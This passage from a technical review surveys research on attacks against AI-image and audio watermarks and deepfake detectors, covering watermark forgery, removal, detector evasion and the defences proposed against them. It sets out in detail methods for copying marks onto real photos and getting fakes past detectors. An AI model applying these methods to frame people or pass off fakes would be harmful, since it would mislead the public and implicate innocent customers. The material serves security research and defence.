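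If the payload identifies customers, a forged watermark can get one of them blamed for an image they didn't make. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who generates a picture of a diving cat. An attacker copies its watermark onto a photograph of the moon landing, and the company's records then identify Alice as the source. In a laboratory demonstration shown in Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition*, the team applied its method to a real photograph of a dog and a cat. The forged copy has slightly shifted edges and a little blur.

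A genuine mark can also make a real photograph look AI-generated. If a company marks everything its editing tool returns, someone can upload a real photograph, ask for a trivial change and get back a marked copy. Attackers who can't run the company's encoder have to learn the signal from marked pictures and reproduce it closely enough for the detector to read. This is harder than removing a mark, which can be done by damaging the signal without knowing its pattern.

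### Averaging many marked pictures

Averaging watermarked pictures reveals a mark that is the same in every one. With 2,500 pictures that carry the toy watermark, the noise left in the estimate is still as strong as the pattern, but the estimate is good enough for forgery. Adding this estimate to a photograph raises the detector's score by the full 10.2 standard deviations, because the noise hardly affects it.

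An estimate from 100 pictures would raise the score by about as much, but it would shift a typical pixel by about five grey levels instead of 1.4. Collecting more pictures therefore mainly makes the forgery harder to see.

Yang, Ci and colleagues, in *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?*, tried this on twelve image watermarks. To estimate each watermark's pattern, they averaged marked pictures and subtracted an average of unmarked ones, which could be unrelated photographs from the internet. When they added Tree-Ring's pattern to clean pictures, its detector accepted every forgery at a 1% false-positive rate, even when the pattern came from five marked pictures. With 500, the detection scores of forged and genuine pictures overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

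Watermarks that vary with the picture were much harder to remove by averaging. HiDDeN's pattern faded to nothing as the team averaged more pictures. After the team subtracted the averaged pattern, more than 95% of the bits were still readable for HiDDeN, RivaGAN and the other watermarks of this kind. Audio watermarks can also contain fixed patterns. Subtracting the average from AudioSeal, a speech watermark, lowered detection from 100% to about 75%.

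An operator can make averaging less effective by using several patterns. In a removal test, Yang and colleagues mixed three Tree-Ring patterns in the attacker's collection. The detector's score after the attack was above 0.7, compared with below 0.2 with one pattern, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance. They consider this a partial remedy because an attacker can still extract something useful from the mixture.

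### Learning a mark from the edits it survives

A watermark's robustness also reveals where its signal is. If a mark survives compression but not a slight rotation, the signal must be in features that compression preserves and rotation disturbs. Jiang, Hu and colleagues use this in *WRATH* to attack watermarks whose design they do not know. They submit edited copies of one marked picture to the detector, which needs to return only yes or no. They then train a network on 1,000 marked pictures to recognise the features that carry the signal. Disturbing these features removes a mark, and pushing an unmarked picture's features towards the average of the marked ones forges one.

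The attack needed fewer than 100 detector queries for each watermark. The team tested seven watermarks, of which only Amazon's was commercial. A thousand pictures from Amazon's Titan image generator cost about $14.40, and Amazon offers a public detector. The attack removed Amazon's watermark from 95% of pictures but mostly failed to forge it. Amazon's detector accepted an average of 14% of unmarked pictures as watermarked after the attack, up from 3.5% before it.

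Forgery worked better on the six academic watermarks. The share of unmarked pictures that passed as watermarked rose by 29 percentage points for HiDDeN, 63 for Stable Signature and 99 for Gaussian Shading. The new method added little for Gaussian Shading, where a much cruder attack gained 95 points. In that attack, the forger asks the generator for a picture of white noise and adds it to another picture.

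The other gains depend partly on lenient thresholds. Jiang and colleagues set each academic detector so that missed marks and false alarms were about equally common. At that setting, Stable Signature's detector flagged 15% to 25% of unmarked pictures before any forgery. A detector set for one false alarm in a million would probably reject many of the forgeries that passed. The unmarked pictures also came from versions of Stable Diffusion, so the experiment did not test whether a forged watermark could discredit a real photograph.

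Giving each customer a different payload offers little protection. Most of the watermarks kept a common signal when the bits changed, and the network still learned it from pictures with up to 50 different payloads. Changing the secret key worked better. With more than 20 keys spread across 100 Gaussian Shading pictures, the network could no longer distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. The attack also seemed ineffective against RivaGAN, which places its signal according to the picture's content.

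In the same experiments, shifting a picture by a few pixels often removed a key-based mark. Jiang and colleagues told Amazon about their findings and are withholding their code.

### Copying a mark from a single picture

The detectors for Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom codes recover a picture's starting noise, and anyone with a similar diffusion model can do the same. To forge a watermark, Müller and colleagues needed only one marked picture and a public model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, without the provider's own model or the watermark's key.

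Their imprinting attack starts from an existing picture, such as a press photograph. It looks for a change to the photograph that makes its inferred starting noise resemble that of the marked picture:

minimise over δ: ‖ I(c + δ) − z ‖

Here c is the photograph in compressed form, δ is the change to it, I is the inversion that estimates starting noise, and z is the noise estimated from the marked picture. The attacker does not need to know which part of z is the watermark, because the attack transfers the whole array. The other attack, re-prompting, uses z to generate a new picture from a prompt of the attacker's choice.

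The table shows how often the forgeries succeeded against four models. For Tree-Ring, success means the watermark was detected at a 1% false-positive rate. For Gaussian Shading, the provider also had to identify the targeted customer out of 100,000, at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The last column gives results for the rival averaging attack, which used 5,000 watermarked pictures.

| Provider's model | Imprinting, Gaussian Shading | Imprinting, Tree-Ring | Re-prompting, Gaussian Shading | Re-prompting, Tree-Ring | Averaging, Tree-Ring |
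|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 89.6% | 100% |
| SDXL | 100% | 99% | 99.5% | 96.8% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 84% | 93.4% | 87.5% | 93% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 23% | 65.6% | 12.8% | 90% |

Müller and colleagues say the figures in the last row are low because FLUX.1 differs most from the attacker's model and Tree-Ring's signal is weaker than Gaussian Shading's. Averaging did far better there, but it needs thousands of pictures with the same watermark. It never succeeded against Gaussian Shading, which used a new key for every picture.

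When the team made several re-prompted versions of each picture and counted a success if any of them passed, the rates for FLUX.1 rose to 88% and 35%. An attacker would need access to a detector to know which version had passed, but could publish all of them without one.

Keeping a model's weights private gives little protection. The attacks transferred well between models that different groups had trained from scratch on different data. Success depended on how similar the models' compression networks were, and many image generators compress pictures in much the same way. *PP-Mark* (2026) later also reported high success rates for imprinting, 92% to 97% against Tree-Ring and 100% against Gaussian Shading, when the attacker used the same model as the watermarker.

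Undetectable watermarks are just as easy to copy. Wang and colleagues attacked pseudorandom codes and Gaussian Shading++ using the provider's own model. The detectors accepted at least 99% of imprinted photographs and 92% to 97% of re-prompted pictures as watermarked.

Imprinting changes the photograph. At the strength shown in the table, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 20 dB, or a typical shift of 25 grey levels per pixel. Müller and colleagues attribute this to slightly displaced edges, which produce large pixel differences without changing the content much. They could also protect faces and lettering by leaving those areas unchanged. Viewers may not notice the changes if they see only the forged copy, but a photographer who kept the original can show that the two files differ.

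### The trace that a forger's model leaves

Müller and colleagues found that requiring a closer match before a provider's detector accepts a mark is not a workable defence against forgery. Many forgeries matched as closely as genuine pictures did after compression, added noise or light cropping, and some matched as closely as untouched ones. A threshold strict enough to exclude the forgeries would also exclude much of the provider's own output.

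Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, look instead for errors that are typical of forgery. A forger whose model differs from the provider's recovers the starting noise imperfectly. To show that some error must remain, they use rate-distortion theory, which describes how accurately anyone can reconstruct a signal from a limited amount of information. Their lower limit simplifies to

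smallest possible error ≥ D + (σ² + D) × 2⁻²ᴿ

where D measures the mismatch between the two models, σ² is the variance of the starting noise, and R is the amount of information that the forger extracts. With σ² = 1 and D = 0.1, raising R from 1 bit to 4 lowers the limit from 0.375 to 0.104. No amount of further information or computing power takes it below 0.1.

This error makes the forged noise vector point in a slightly different direction from the reference noise, and it changes the correlations between neighbouring values. A detector can rebuild the reference noise, measure either effect and reject a picture before accepting its watermark.

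The theory offers limited reassurance. Lee and colleagues describe it as an abstraction, not an exact account of inversion. If the forger has the provider's own model, D is zero and the guaranteed error disappears. Even when D is positive, the error must be larger than the error from ordinary editing to be useful, and the formula does not show that it is.

Lee and colleagues report that their method worked across many kinds of forgery and tolerated common edits. Wang and colleagues got much worse results. The test of direction flagged 66% to 71% of re-prompted pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older relative of the provider's model, but only 20% to 34% of those made with the provider's own model. It also flagged at least 95% of blurred genuine pictures. The test of correlations rarely flagged genuine pictures but missed most forgeries. Wang's team had adapted both tests to other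 watermarks and was comparing them with its own design, so the comparison was not neutral. The false alarms on blurred pictures are still hard to dismiss, because they appeared with both watermarks and both sets of prompts.

### Tying the mark to the content

A forger copies a mark from a picture of something else, so a detector can look for a mismatch between the mark and the picture's content. *SemBind* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) makes the mark depend on what the picture shows. The provider first generates a spare picture from the customer's prompt, and a private network summarises its content as a string of bits. These bits determine which signs in the starting noise the provider flips before generating the final picture. The detector computes the bits again from the picture it receives and flips the signs back. A forged picture has different content and yields different bits, so the detector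 flips the wrong signs.

The provider chooses what share of the signs the content controls. If it chooses half, a forgery leaves about a quarter of the signs wrong, because the bits of two unrelated pictures disagree about half the time. With a pseudorandom code, which is built to tolerate damage, a parity check on three positions then still passes 56% of the time. Over thousands of checks, that is distinguishable from 50%, so the forgery is detected as watermarked. If the content controlled every sign, half of them would be wrong and the forgery would fail. But blurring or compression also changes some content bits in genuine pictures, and each changed bit would spoil twice as many signs as when the content controls half.

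SemBind gives the same result for a rejected forgery as for an unmarked picture, so the provider never learns that someone is copying its marks. Wang and colleagues designed Tripwire-WM, the scheme in *Reject and Report*, to alert the provider. It checks the picture against the content summary stored in the sizes of the noise values. If the mark is present but the summary describes a different picture, the detector reports a forgery. If heavy editing has made the summary unreadable, the detector normally returns "unverified", which rejects the picture without reporting a forgery.

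The table compares these defences in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the forger had the provider's own model. Each range covers two underlying watermarks and two prompt sets.

| Defence | Re-prompted forgeries accepted | Imprinted photographs accepted | Genuine pictures reported as forged after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92–97% | 99–100% | No such verdict |
| Direction of the noise | 62–76% | 92–98% | 96–98% |
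| Correlations in the noise | 66–83% | 98–100% | 0.2–3.1% |
| SemBind | 17–61% | 9–55% | No such verdict |
| Tripwire-WM | 1.4–13% | 0% | 0.5–0.8% |

SemBind did better when the forger had to use Stable Diffusion 1.5, and at most 20% of forgeries of either kind then passed. However, it also made the detector accept fewer genuine pictures. With pseudorandom codes and prompts from Stable Diffusion users, the detector accepted 60% of blurred genuine pictures, down from 84% without SemBind. Tripwire-WM stayed within about three percentage points of the underlying watermark under every edit tested. It accepted no imprinted photographs, although each setting had only 100 of them.

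Forgeries that pass Tripwire-WM tend to resemble the picture the mark came from. With the users' prompts, the detector accepted 4% of re-prompted pictures when the old and new prompts were least alike, and about a quarter when they were most alike. A forger who can choose among many marked pictures could look for one whose subject is close to that of the intended fake. Someone who knows the design can also scramble the sizes of the noise values so that the detector rejects the forgery without raising an alert.

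Tripwire-WM generates every picture twice, which roughly doubles the customer's wait. It also depends on keeping the summarising network secret, so outsiders cannot run the detector. Unlike the watermark key, the network's secrecy is not protected by any cryptographic guarantee.

When an alert comes, the serial number in the mark identifies the picture the forger copied, which may help the provider find the forger's account. But the forger may have copied a picture that somebody else posted, in which case the serial number leads to another victim's account.

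#### Keeping a record of every picture

A provider could also store a description of each picture it generates and compare a suspect picture with the record to which its mark points. Lee and colleagues rule out storing every picture's original generative features as unfeasible at scale, but the space needed depends on what the provider keeps. For 100 billion pictures, roughly the number of images and videos that Google has marked, storing each picture's 16,384 starting noise values at two bytes per value would take about 3,300 terabytes. Storing a 128-bit summary of each picture's values would take only 1.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk.

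Storing the summary instead of hiding it in the noise lets the provider compute it from the finished picture rather than a draft. The detector can then require a closer match, and the provider doesn't need to generate anything twice. However, the provider keeps a lasting record of what its customers' pictures show. The method also can't cover an open model that people run on their own computers.

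The mark still has to lead to the right record. Wang and colleagues found that 1.4% of pairs of unrelated pictures passed Tripwire-WM's content check. That rate is tolerable when the detector makes one comparison, but searching 100 billion summaries with the same check would return about 1.4 billion matches. If editing destroys the serial number, the provider needs a much more detailed description of each picture to find its record.

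### Why robustness helps the forger

Zhang and colleagues point out that everyday editing and forgery both appear to the detector as errors in the recovered noise. A watermark designed to tolerate more errors from one therefore also tolerates more from the other. Content checks test something besides the noise, so they weaken this link but don't eliminate it.

Instead of copying a mark, a forger may be able to edit a picture that already has one. Suppose a customer generates a picture of a flooded street, and someone else repaints a shop sign to name a real business, or replaces a stranger's face with a politician's. If the new part covers 2% of the picture, the toy watermark's score falls only from 10.2 to 10.0, still far above the threshold. The detector would correctly find the company's mark, even though the company's model didn't make the harmful part.

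Some of the edits that designers most want a watermark to survive are also among the most useful to forgers. Google's tests of SynthID, for example, include laying text over the picture. If a mark survives a harmless caption, a forger can add a defamatory one in the same place without destroying the mark.

A content summary catches such changes only if they alter enough of its bits. SemBind and Tripwire-WM are poorly suited to catching small changes, because both compare the summary of one picture with that of another made from the same prompt. Their networks therefore learn to ignore the usual differences between such pictures. Two pictures of "a politician on a flooded street" will usually show different faces and shop signs, so replacing a face or a sign may well leave the summary close enough to pass.

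The new face would change a more detailed summary, but cropping and compression would also change more of its bits, so the detector would reject more genuine pictures. Limiting how much of a picture may change would not solve the problem either, because cropping out half the sky usually leaves the meaning of a street scene intact, while changing one digit of a house number can direct an accusation at a different family.

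## How synthetic media passes as real, and how watermarks mislead detectors

Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated scene of a flood as news has to get past both AI-media detectors and watermark detectors. An invisible change computed to fool them can work, but so can ordinary editing, which adds no hidden signal and is often enough. Watermarks can also mislead AI-media detectors, because they alter the same faint detail that many of these detectors rely on. Depending on the detector's training, a watermark can make it miss fakes or flag real recordings.

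### What AI-media detectors look for

Most AI-media detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic media. Developers do not specify which clues to use, and Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) explain in *RobustSora* that the networks tend to learn whatever separates the two groups most easily, whether or not it has anything to do with fakery. Some image generators, for instance, leave regular patterns in the fine detail when they enlarge a small array of numbers into a full picture. Video detectors can also use inconsistent motion between frames. Deepfake detectors, which mostly deal with swapped or altered faces, often rely on flaws where the new face blends into the original picture.

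The clues that reveal one generator's fakes may not reveal another's. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested a detector from 2020 on pictures from four newer models. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture, was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. After they retrained it on pictures from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.99.

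*Are Watermarks Bugs for Deepfake Detectors?* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) points to evidence that many detectors learn the patterns that make a picture fake and classify everything else as real. If so, a forger can evade them by disturbing those patterns, without having to imitate a camera.

### Invisible changes computed against a detector

The forger's calculation is the adversarial search described earlier, with an AI-media detector as the target. If the forger cannot inspect that detector, other detectors can stand in for it. Eddoubi and colleagues write the search against M detectors at once as

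maximise over δ: (1/M) × Σ L(fₘ(x + δ), y), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

Here x is the picture, δ the change, y the correct label, fₘ one of the detectors and L its error. Averaging over several detectors favours changes that exploit their shared weaknesses, and these are more likely to work on a detector the forger has never seen.

Eddoubi and colleagues used seven detectors to compute changes to 19,200 generated and 4,800 real pictures, meant to make detectors misclassify them. Three attack methods at three strengths produced 216,000 altered pictures, and every detector they tested outside those seven did worse on them. They also altered a fake picture that had spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market. The commercial detector Sightengine classified the original as fake with 70% confidence, but classified the altered version as real with 91% confidence,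 even though the change had been computed on a different detector.

These tests are demanding because the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels at the lowest setting and 32 at the highest, whereas many watermarks shift a typical pixel by one or two. The researchers also saved the pictures without lossy compression, which could have weakened the attack. They say that a detector that fails on this collection is not robust, but one that passes may still be fooled by an attack computed specifically for that detector.

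#### Detectors that work by reconstruction

Some detectors have no trained classifier to attack. They use the compression network, or autoencoder, of an image generator such as Stable Diffusion. The detector compresses a picture, rebuilds it and measures the difference:

reconstruction error = d(x, D(E(x)))

The detector compresses a picture x with the encoder E of a generator's autoencoder, turns the result back into pixels with the decoder D, and uses d to measure how different the two pictures look. The generator's own pictures came out of D, so the autoencoder can usually rebuild them accurately. A photograph contains detail that the autoencoder cannot represent as well, so its error is larger. The detector therefore labels pictures with a small error as synthetic. It can cover several generators by trying each one's autoencoder and taking the smallest error.

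In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) got detectors to classify generated images as real by making the images harder to reconstruct. One attack searches for the small change that moves the compressed version furthest from the original. The other directly increases the reconstruction error. Neither requires details of the detector, because both target the principle it works by.

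One study tested three detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 100 real photographs and 300 synthetic pictures from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, altering only the synthetic pictures. Changes of at most 3 or 4 grey levels generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate the fakes as more authentic than the photographs.

The attack transferred between autoencoders, so a forger does not need to know which ones the detector uses. Light JPEG compression restored a little of the detectors' accuracy, but heavier compression reduced it again. The more effective attack, which directly raises the reconstruction error, also changed the images more noticeably, according to an automatic measure of appearance.

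RDD normally includes a second check, left out of the main tests, that measures how well the diffusion model can remove noise from the compressed picture. On untouched Midjourney pictures, this check was close to guessing. It improved as the attack grew stronger, because the attack pushed the pictures away from what the model normally produces. The attack therefore leaves a trace, as the watermark removers discussed earlier do. The check helped considerably against the first attack and much less against the second.

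Demchenko and colleagues call the weakness inherent because the same altered pictures fool different detectors that all rely on reconstruction error. The autoencoders that defenders use are also usually public, which helps forgers. The result is less certain for pictures from proprietary generators, whose autoencoders a forger may not have. The attack may also fail against trained classifiers, and the researchers leave attacking both kinds of detector to future work.

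### Ordinary processing and retouching

The computed changes above are hidden signals, much like watermarks. Resizing, recompressing or retouching a picture can also defeat a detector, but these edits hide no signal and may be plainly visible. A detector that withstands computed changes may still fail on everyday pictures.

*Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) describes detectors that do very well on standard collections but collapse on pictures people have shared online. Its test set contains 10,000 real and generated pictures from four social media platforms. Better design and training choices raised the AUROC of four types of detector by an average of 26.87% under such conditions, so part of the weakness comes from training on pictures that are too clean. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) confines computed changes to visible bands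 like those in memes and allows for a platform's resizing and compression, and many fakes still passed as real.

#### WildFakeToolBench

In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how well someone without expertise could evade detection using advice from the internet. They collected 220 public sources, including forums and photography tutorials, and used a language model to turn the advice into 156 working image operations. They did not use detector outputs to adjust the operations. They applied them to 105 pictures, made by giving the same 21 prompts to five generators, and tested six detectors on the results.

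For each picture and operation, the language model proposed five settings. An operation succeeded if at least one setting made the detector classify a fake as real. The team counted only fakes that the detector had correctly identified before processing.

| Detector | Fakes caught before processing, of 105 | Success of the best operation | Success of the average operation | Best of six standard operations |
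|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 45.5% | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25.3% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| FakeShield | 64 | 46.9% | 11.6% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72 | 66.7% | 21.9% | 33.8% |
| Community Forensics | 48 | 95.8% | 21.8% | 41.7% |
| AIDE | 85 | 100% | 23.1% | 55.3% |

For every detector, at least one operation worked on a substantial share of pictures, but most achieved little. An operation that did well against one detector could be nearly useless against another. A forger who picks an operation at random will usually fail, but has much better odds if they can submit many versions and see the detector's verdicts. When the team combined operations from a pool of eight, some combination worked on more than 80% of pictures for every detector. This is a worst case, because it allows up to 1,275 versions of each picture and the team had chosen the pool for its success on the same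 pictures.

Some outputs may also be visibly damaged, because Li and colleagues accepted any with a structural similarity to the original of at least 0.75, where 1 means identical. On the same measure, the attack on reconstruction-based detectors scored about 0.96 at 3 grey levels. The test set contained no real photographs, so it is unclear from the figures whether a detector still recognised processed fakes or tended to call any processed picture real.

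#### Retouching by commercial image models

A general-purpose image model can retouch the flaws that deepfake detectors rely on. In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 100 pictures from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces, and asked several image models to make ordinary photographic improvements. The requests did not mention deepfakes or detectors.

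The researchers tested three deepfake detectors and three detectors of fully AI-generated images. They set each detector's threshold on 1,000 real portraits, once to allow a 1% false alarm rate and once to allow 10%. The table shows the share of fakes flagged when every picture received the same request.

| Detectors | False alarms allowed | Before retouching | Qwen | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
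| Deepfake detectors, average | 1% | 66% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Deepfake detectors, average | 10% | 82% | 27% | 32% | 8% |
| AI-image detectors, average | 1% | 11% | 49% | 11% | 6% |
| AI-image detectors, average | 10% | 34% | 70% | 49% | 36% |

Requests tailored to each picture lowered the deepfake detectors' average detection rate to 1% for ChatGPT and 0% for Gemini at the stricter setting. When the researchers asked Qwen, a model with public weights, to reproduce the pictures unchanged, the detectors still flagged 57% to 58% of them, so passing a picture through a model does not explain the whole effect.

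Retouching a deepfake with an image generator replaces the traces of the face swap with the generator's own, so a detector of AI-generated images should catch the result. Hive's commercial detector flagged none of the original deepfakes as AI-generated, but it flagged 96% of those retouched by Qwen. For those retouched by ChatGPT, it flagged 15% at the strict threshold and 94% at the loose one, which also wrongly flagged one in ten real portraits.

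A fraudster also needs the face to remain recognisable. Amazon's face-comparison service matched most faces retouched by Gemini to the originals, but fewer of those retouched by ChatGPT, which tended to redraw the face. ChatGPT's retouching also worked on general AI-generated pictures, cutting the Hive detector's success from 83% to 14% at the strict threshold.

In Kim and colleagues' test on an old collection of deepfakes, one of the three detectors caught only 31% at the strict threshold even before retouching. The other two caught far more before retouching but almost none afterwards, so weak detectors do not explain the result. A company that watermarks everything its model returns can use its own program to recognise retouched deepfakes that other detectors miss, although the watermark does not show that someone swapped the face.

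### When a watermark hides a fake

Using watermarks and detectors together assumes that they do not interfere with each other. Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,824 real portraits and as many fakes from four generators. They marked the pictures with three learned watermarks, MBRS, FaceSigns and SepMark, and ran them through detectors trained on unwatermarked images.

The detectors missed more fakes when the fakes were watermarked. Xception caught 20.8% of unmarked fakes but only 10.9% to 17.5% of marked ones, depending on the watermark. EfficientNet's detection rate fell from 52.7% to between 28.3% and 45.3%. Both still recognised at least 98% of real portraits as real. The detectors were poor to begin with, so these figures don't show how much a watermark would harm a good detector's performance.

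Wu and colleagues explain that the watermark overlaps with the faint signals of forgery, making them harder to recognise. A detector that classifies pictures as real unless it finds those signals then mistakes the fake for a real picture. Other changes to the pictures did not always have this effect. After JPEG compression, for example, EfficientNet labelled almost every picture fake, including 99% of the real ones.

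In *Robust deepfake detector against deep image watermarking*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed on another collection of faces that watermarks can mislead deepfake detectors. Three common networks became less accurate when half or all of the test pictures carried MBRS or FaceSigns watermarks.

#### AdvMark: a watermark that helps the detector

Wu and colleagues reasoned that if a watermark can push a detector towards the wrong answer, it could also push it towards the right one. Their method, AdvMark, takes a trained watermark encoder and decoder and continues training them alongside an existing deepfake detector, whose weights stay fixed. The combined training error now includes the detector's classification error on the marked picture, measured against the true label. If the detector classifies a marked fake as real, training adjusts the encoder so that its marks make such pictures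 look more fake to the detector. For real portraits, it adjusts the encoder in the opposite direction. The decoder trains at the same time, so the payload stays readable. Because the detector does not change, people who already use it benefit without an update.

When Wu and colleagues started from MBRS and trained AdvMark against Xception, the share of marked fakes that Xception caught rose from 17.5% to 99.8%. A version that started from SepMark and was trained against three detectors also helped several of the six others, which on average caught 69.5% of marked fakes, compared with 44.0% of unmarked ones.

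The benefit does not always transfer to other detectors. The MBRS version trained against Xception reduced another detector's success on fakes from 59.7% without a watermark to 1.9%, perhaps because the watermark relies on features that affect the two detectors in opposite ways. Training against three detectors also made the MBRS watermark more visible, raising the typical pixel shift from about 1.6 grey levels to 3.4, but barely changed the visibility of the SepMark version.

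In use, the encoder receives the picture and the payload but not the correct label. To push fakes one way and real portraits the other, it must have learned to tell them apart itself. The test fakes came from the same four generators as the training fakes, so its near-perfect results may not hold for a new generator. If the encoder misclassifies a new fake as a real portrait, its mark could help the fake pass as real. A company that marks only its own output could avoid this problem because it knows every picture is synthetic.

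Yu and colleagues instead change the detector by adding a small network in front of it to filter out features likely to interfere with its classification. They trained this network with HiDDeN watermarks as a stand-in for unknown ones. Their system was about 10 percentage points more accurate than other detectors when half the pictures carried a FaceSigns watermark, and about 20 points more accurate when all of them did. With MBRS watermarks, it was about as accurate as the others.

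### Mixed evidence from speech

Researchers have found similar interference in speech, but disagree about its size. They usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

In *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) watermarked both real and fake speech, so the watermark's presence could not help a detector tell them apart. When 75% of recordings in a collection called In-the-Wild carried WavMark, a watermark from Microsoft, a detector's error rate rose from 7.3% to 9.9%. With AudioSeal, a newer watermark, it rose only to 7.5%.

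Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, report far greater damage from WavMark on some collections. On part of ASVspoof 2021, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech, the error rates of the best three of the seven detectors they tested rose from 2–3% to almost 30%. The same three detectors' error rates barely changed on In-the-Wild and two other varied collections. They suggest that detectors rely on more fragile clues in clean studio recordings.

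That explanation is plausible, but the results give reason for caution. The seven detectors had very different designs and began with errors between 2.2% and 11.5%, yet all ended between 29.3% and 30.8%. Such uniform results are easier to explain by a peculiarity of the marked files than by seven separate weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector of the same type on the same part of ASVspoof 2021, using a mixture of nine watermarks. About one recording in eight carried WavMark. If WavMark were so harmful, it alone should have raised the error by roughly three points, but the whole mixture raised it only from 3.0% to 3.7%.

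### The watermark shortcut

A watermark does far more damage when it appears on the fakes in a detector's training data but not on the real recordings. The network can then separate them by the mark alone and may learn little about synthetic speech. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, tested this with PerTh, an inaudible watermark that the open speech generator Chatterbox adds by default. Müller works at Resemble AI, which makes both PerTh and Chatterbox.

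Müller and Debus trained two copies of a detector called AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, an earlier collection in the same series. One copy learned from the original recordings, and the other from a version with PerTh added to every fake but not to the real speech. They then tested both on 71,237 recordings, varying which ones carried the mark. They trimmed silence from the beginning and end because earlier detectors had used its length to tell fake speech from real. The table gives equal error rates, averaged over three training runs.

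| Test recordings | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes marked, real speech unmarked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech marked, fakes unmarked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| ASVspoof 2021, nothing marked | 14.3% | 23.0% |
| In-the-Wild, nothing marked | 18.7% | 27.4% |

In the first row, the detector trained on marked fakes looks almost perfect because the test has the same flaw as the training data. When the fakes were unmarked, the detector missed 80% of them at its normal threshold, compared with 37% for the other copy. It flagged 58% of real recordings as fake when they carried the mark, compared with 0.3% for the other copy. It was also about nine points worse on two collections it had not trained on, so the shortcut harms detection even when nobody tampers with a recording.

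The 17.4% equal error rate in the fourth row assumes that the operator can move the threshold to suit marked recordings. It therefore understates the problem at the normal threshold, where the detector flagged 58% of the real speech.

Two other detector designs gave similar results. Their error rates were 0.3% and 0.5% when the fakes carried the watermark, 20.2% and 21.9% when the fakes lost it, and 80.3% and 67.0% when only the real speech carried it. The versions trained without watermarks stayed between 5.4% and 10.8% throughout.

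#### A commercial detector

To test whether a commercial detector used the shortcut, Müller and Debus built WASP, a collection of about 7,000 clips based on some 1,400 recordings of real speech and output from six speech generators with their built-in watermarks switched off. Each recording appears without a watermark and with each of several watermarks, so any difference in a detector's scores for the versions can come only from the watermark. They submitted English clips to a commercial detector, which they could access only through its public interface.

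| Mark added to real speech | Real clips flagged as fake | Average "fakeness" score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 7.8% |
| WavMark | 0% | 4.3% |
| AudioSeal | 7% | 13.0% |
| All four | 8% | 15.9% |
| SilentCipher | 10% | 13.1% |
| PerTh | 13% | 19.3% |

The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech from Chatterbox and two related generators, all of which add PerTh by default, so the shortcut is a convincing explanation for the rise from 4% to 13%. The smaller rise with AudioSeal could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 clips per watermark. Müller and Debus suspect that other marked speech in the training data explains the results for SilentCipher and AudioSeal, but the vendor has confirmed this only for PerTh.

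Removing the mark did not help fakes get past the commercial detector, which flagged almost all of them with or without it, probably because its training data was more varied. In the laboratory experiment, every training fake carried PerTh, so a missing mark was a reliable sign of real speech. If many training fakes have no mark, its absence is weak evidence of real speech, and the network has to learn other clues. The network can still treat the mark's presence as strong evidence of fakery, so real speech that carries the mark can still be flagged as fake.

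#### Breaking the link between mark and label

Müller and Debus removed the shortcut by training a new detector on two copies of every recording, one clean and one with the PerTh watermark, so the watermark no longer indicated whether a recording was real or fake. On audio without watermarks, the new detector's error was 14.4% for the original test, 14.6% for ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% for In-the-Wild, close to that of the detector trained without watermarks. Adding PerTh to real speech changed the new detector's false-positive rate by less than one percentage point.

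The remedy may have to cover each watermark separately. Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on real and fake speech marked with several watermarks, and found no consistent benefit. When 75% of the In-the-Wild dataset carried watermarks absent from training, the error was 15.7%, compared with 13.4% for a detector trained only on clean speech. They were trying to make a detector tolerate watermarks in general, which is harder than stopping it from treating one known mark as proof.

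### Training detectors on media from the web

*RobustSora*, by Wang and colleagues, reports the same kind of shortcut with the visible marks that commercial video generators add. They removed these marks from generated videos and added copies to real ones. The accuracy of ten detectors changed by between −9.4 and +1.6 percentage points. For videos from OpenAI's Sora 2, it fell by 11 to 14 points. At most two points of the change came from repairing the picture where a mark had been removed. Training detectors on videos with altered marks recovered three to four points. A developer can see a logo and crop it out, but will not notice an imperceptible watermark without a program that reads it.

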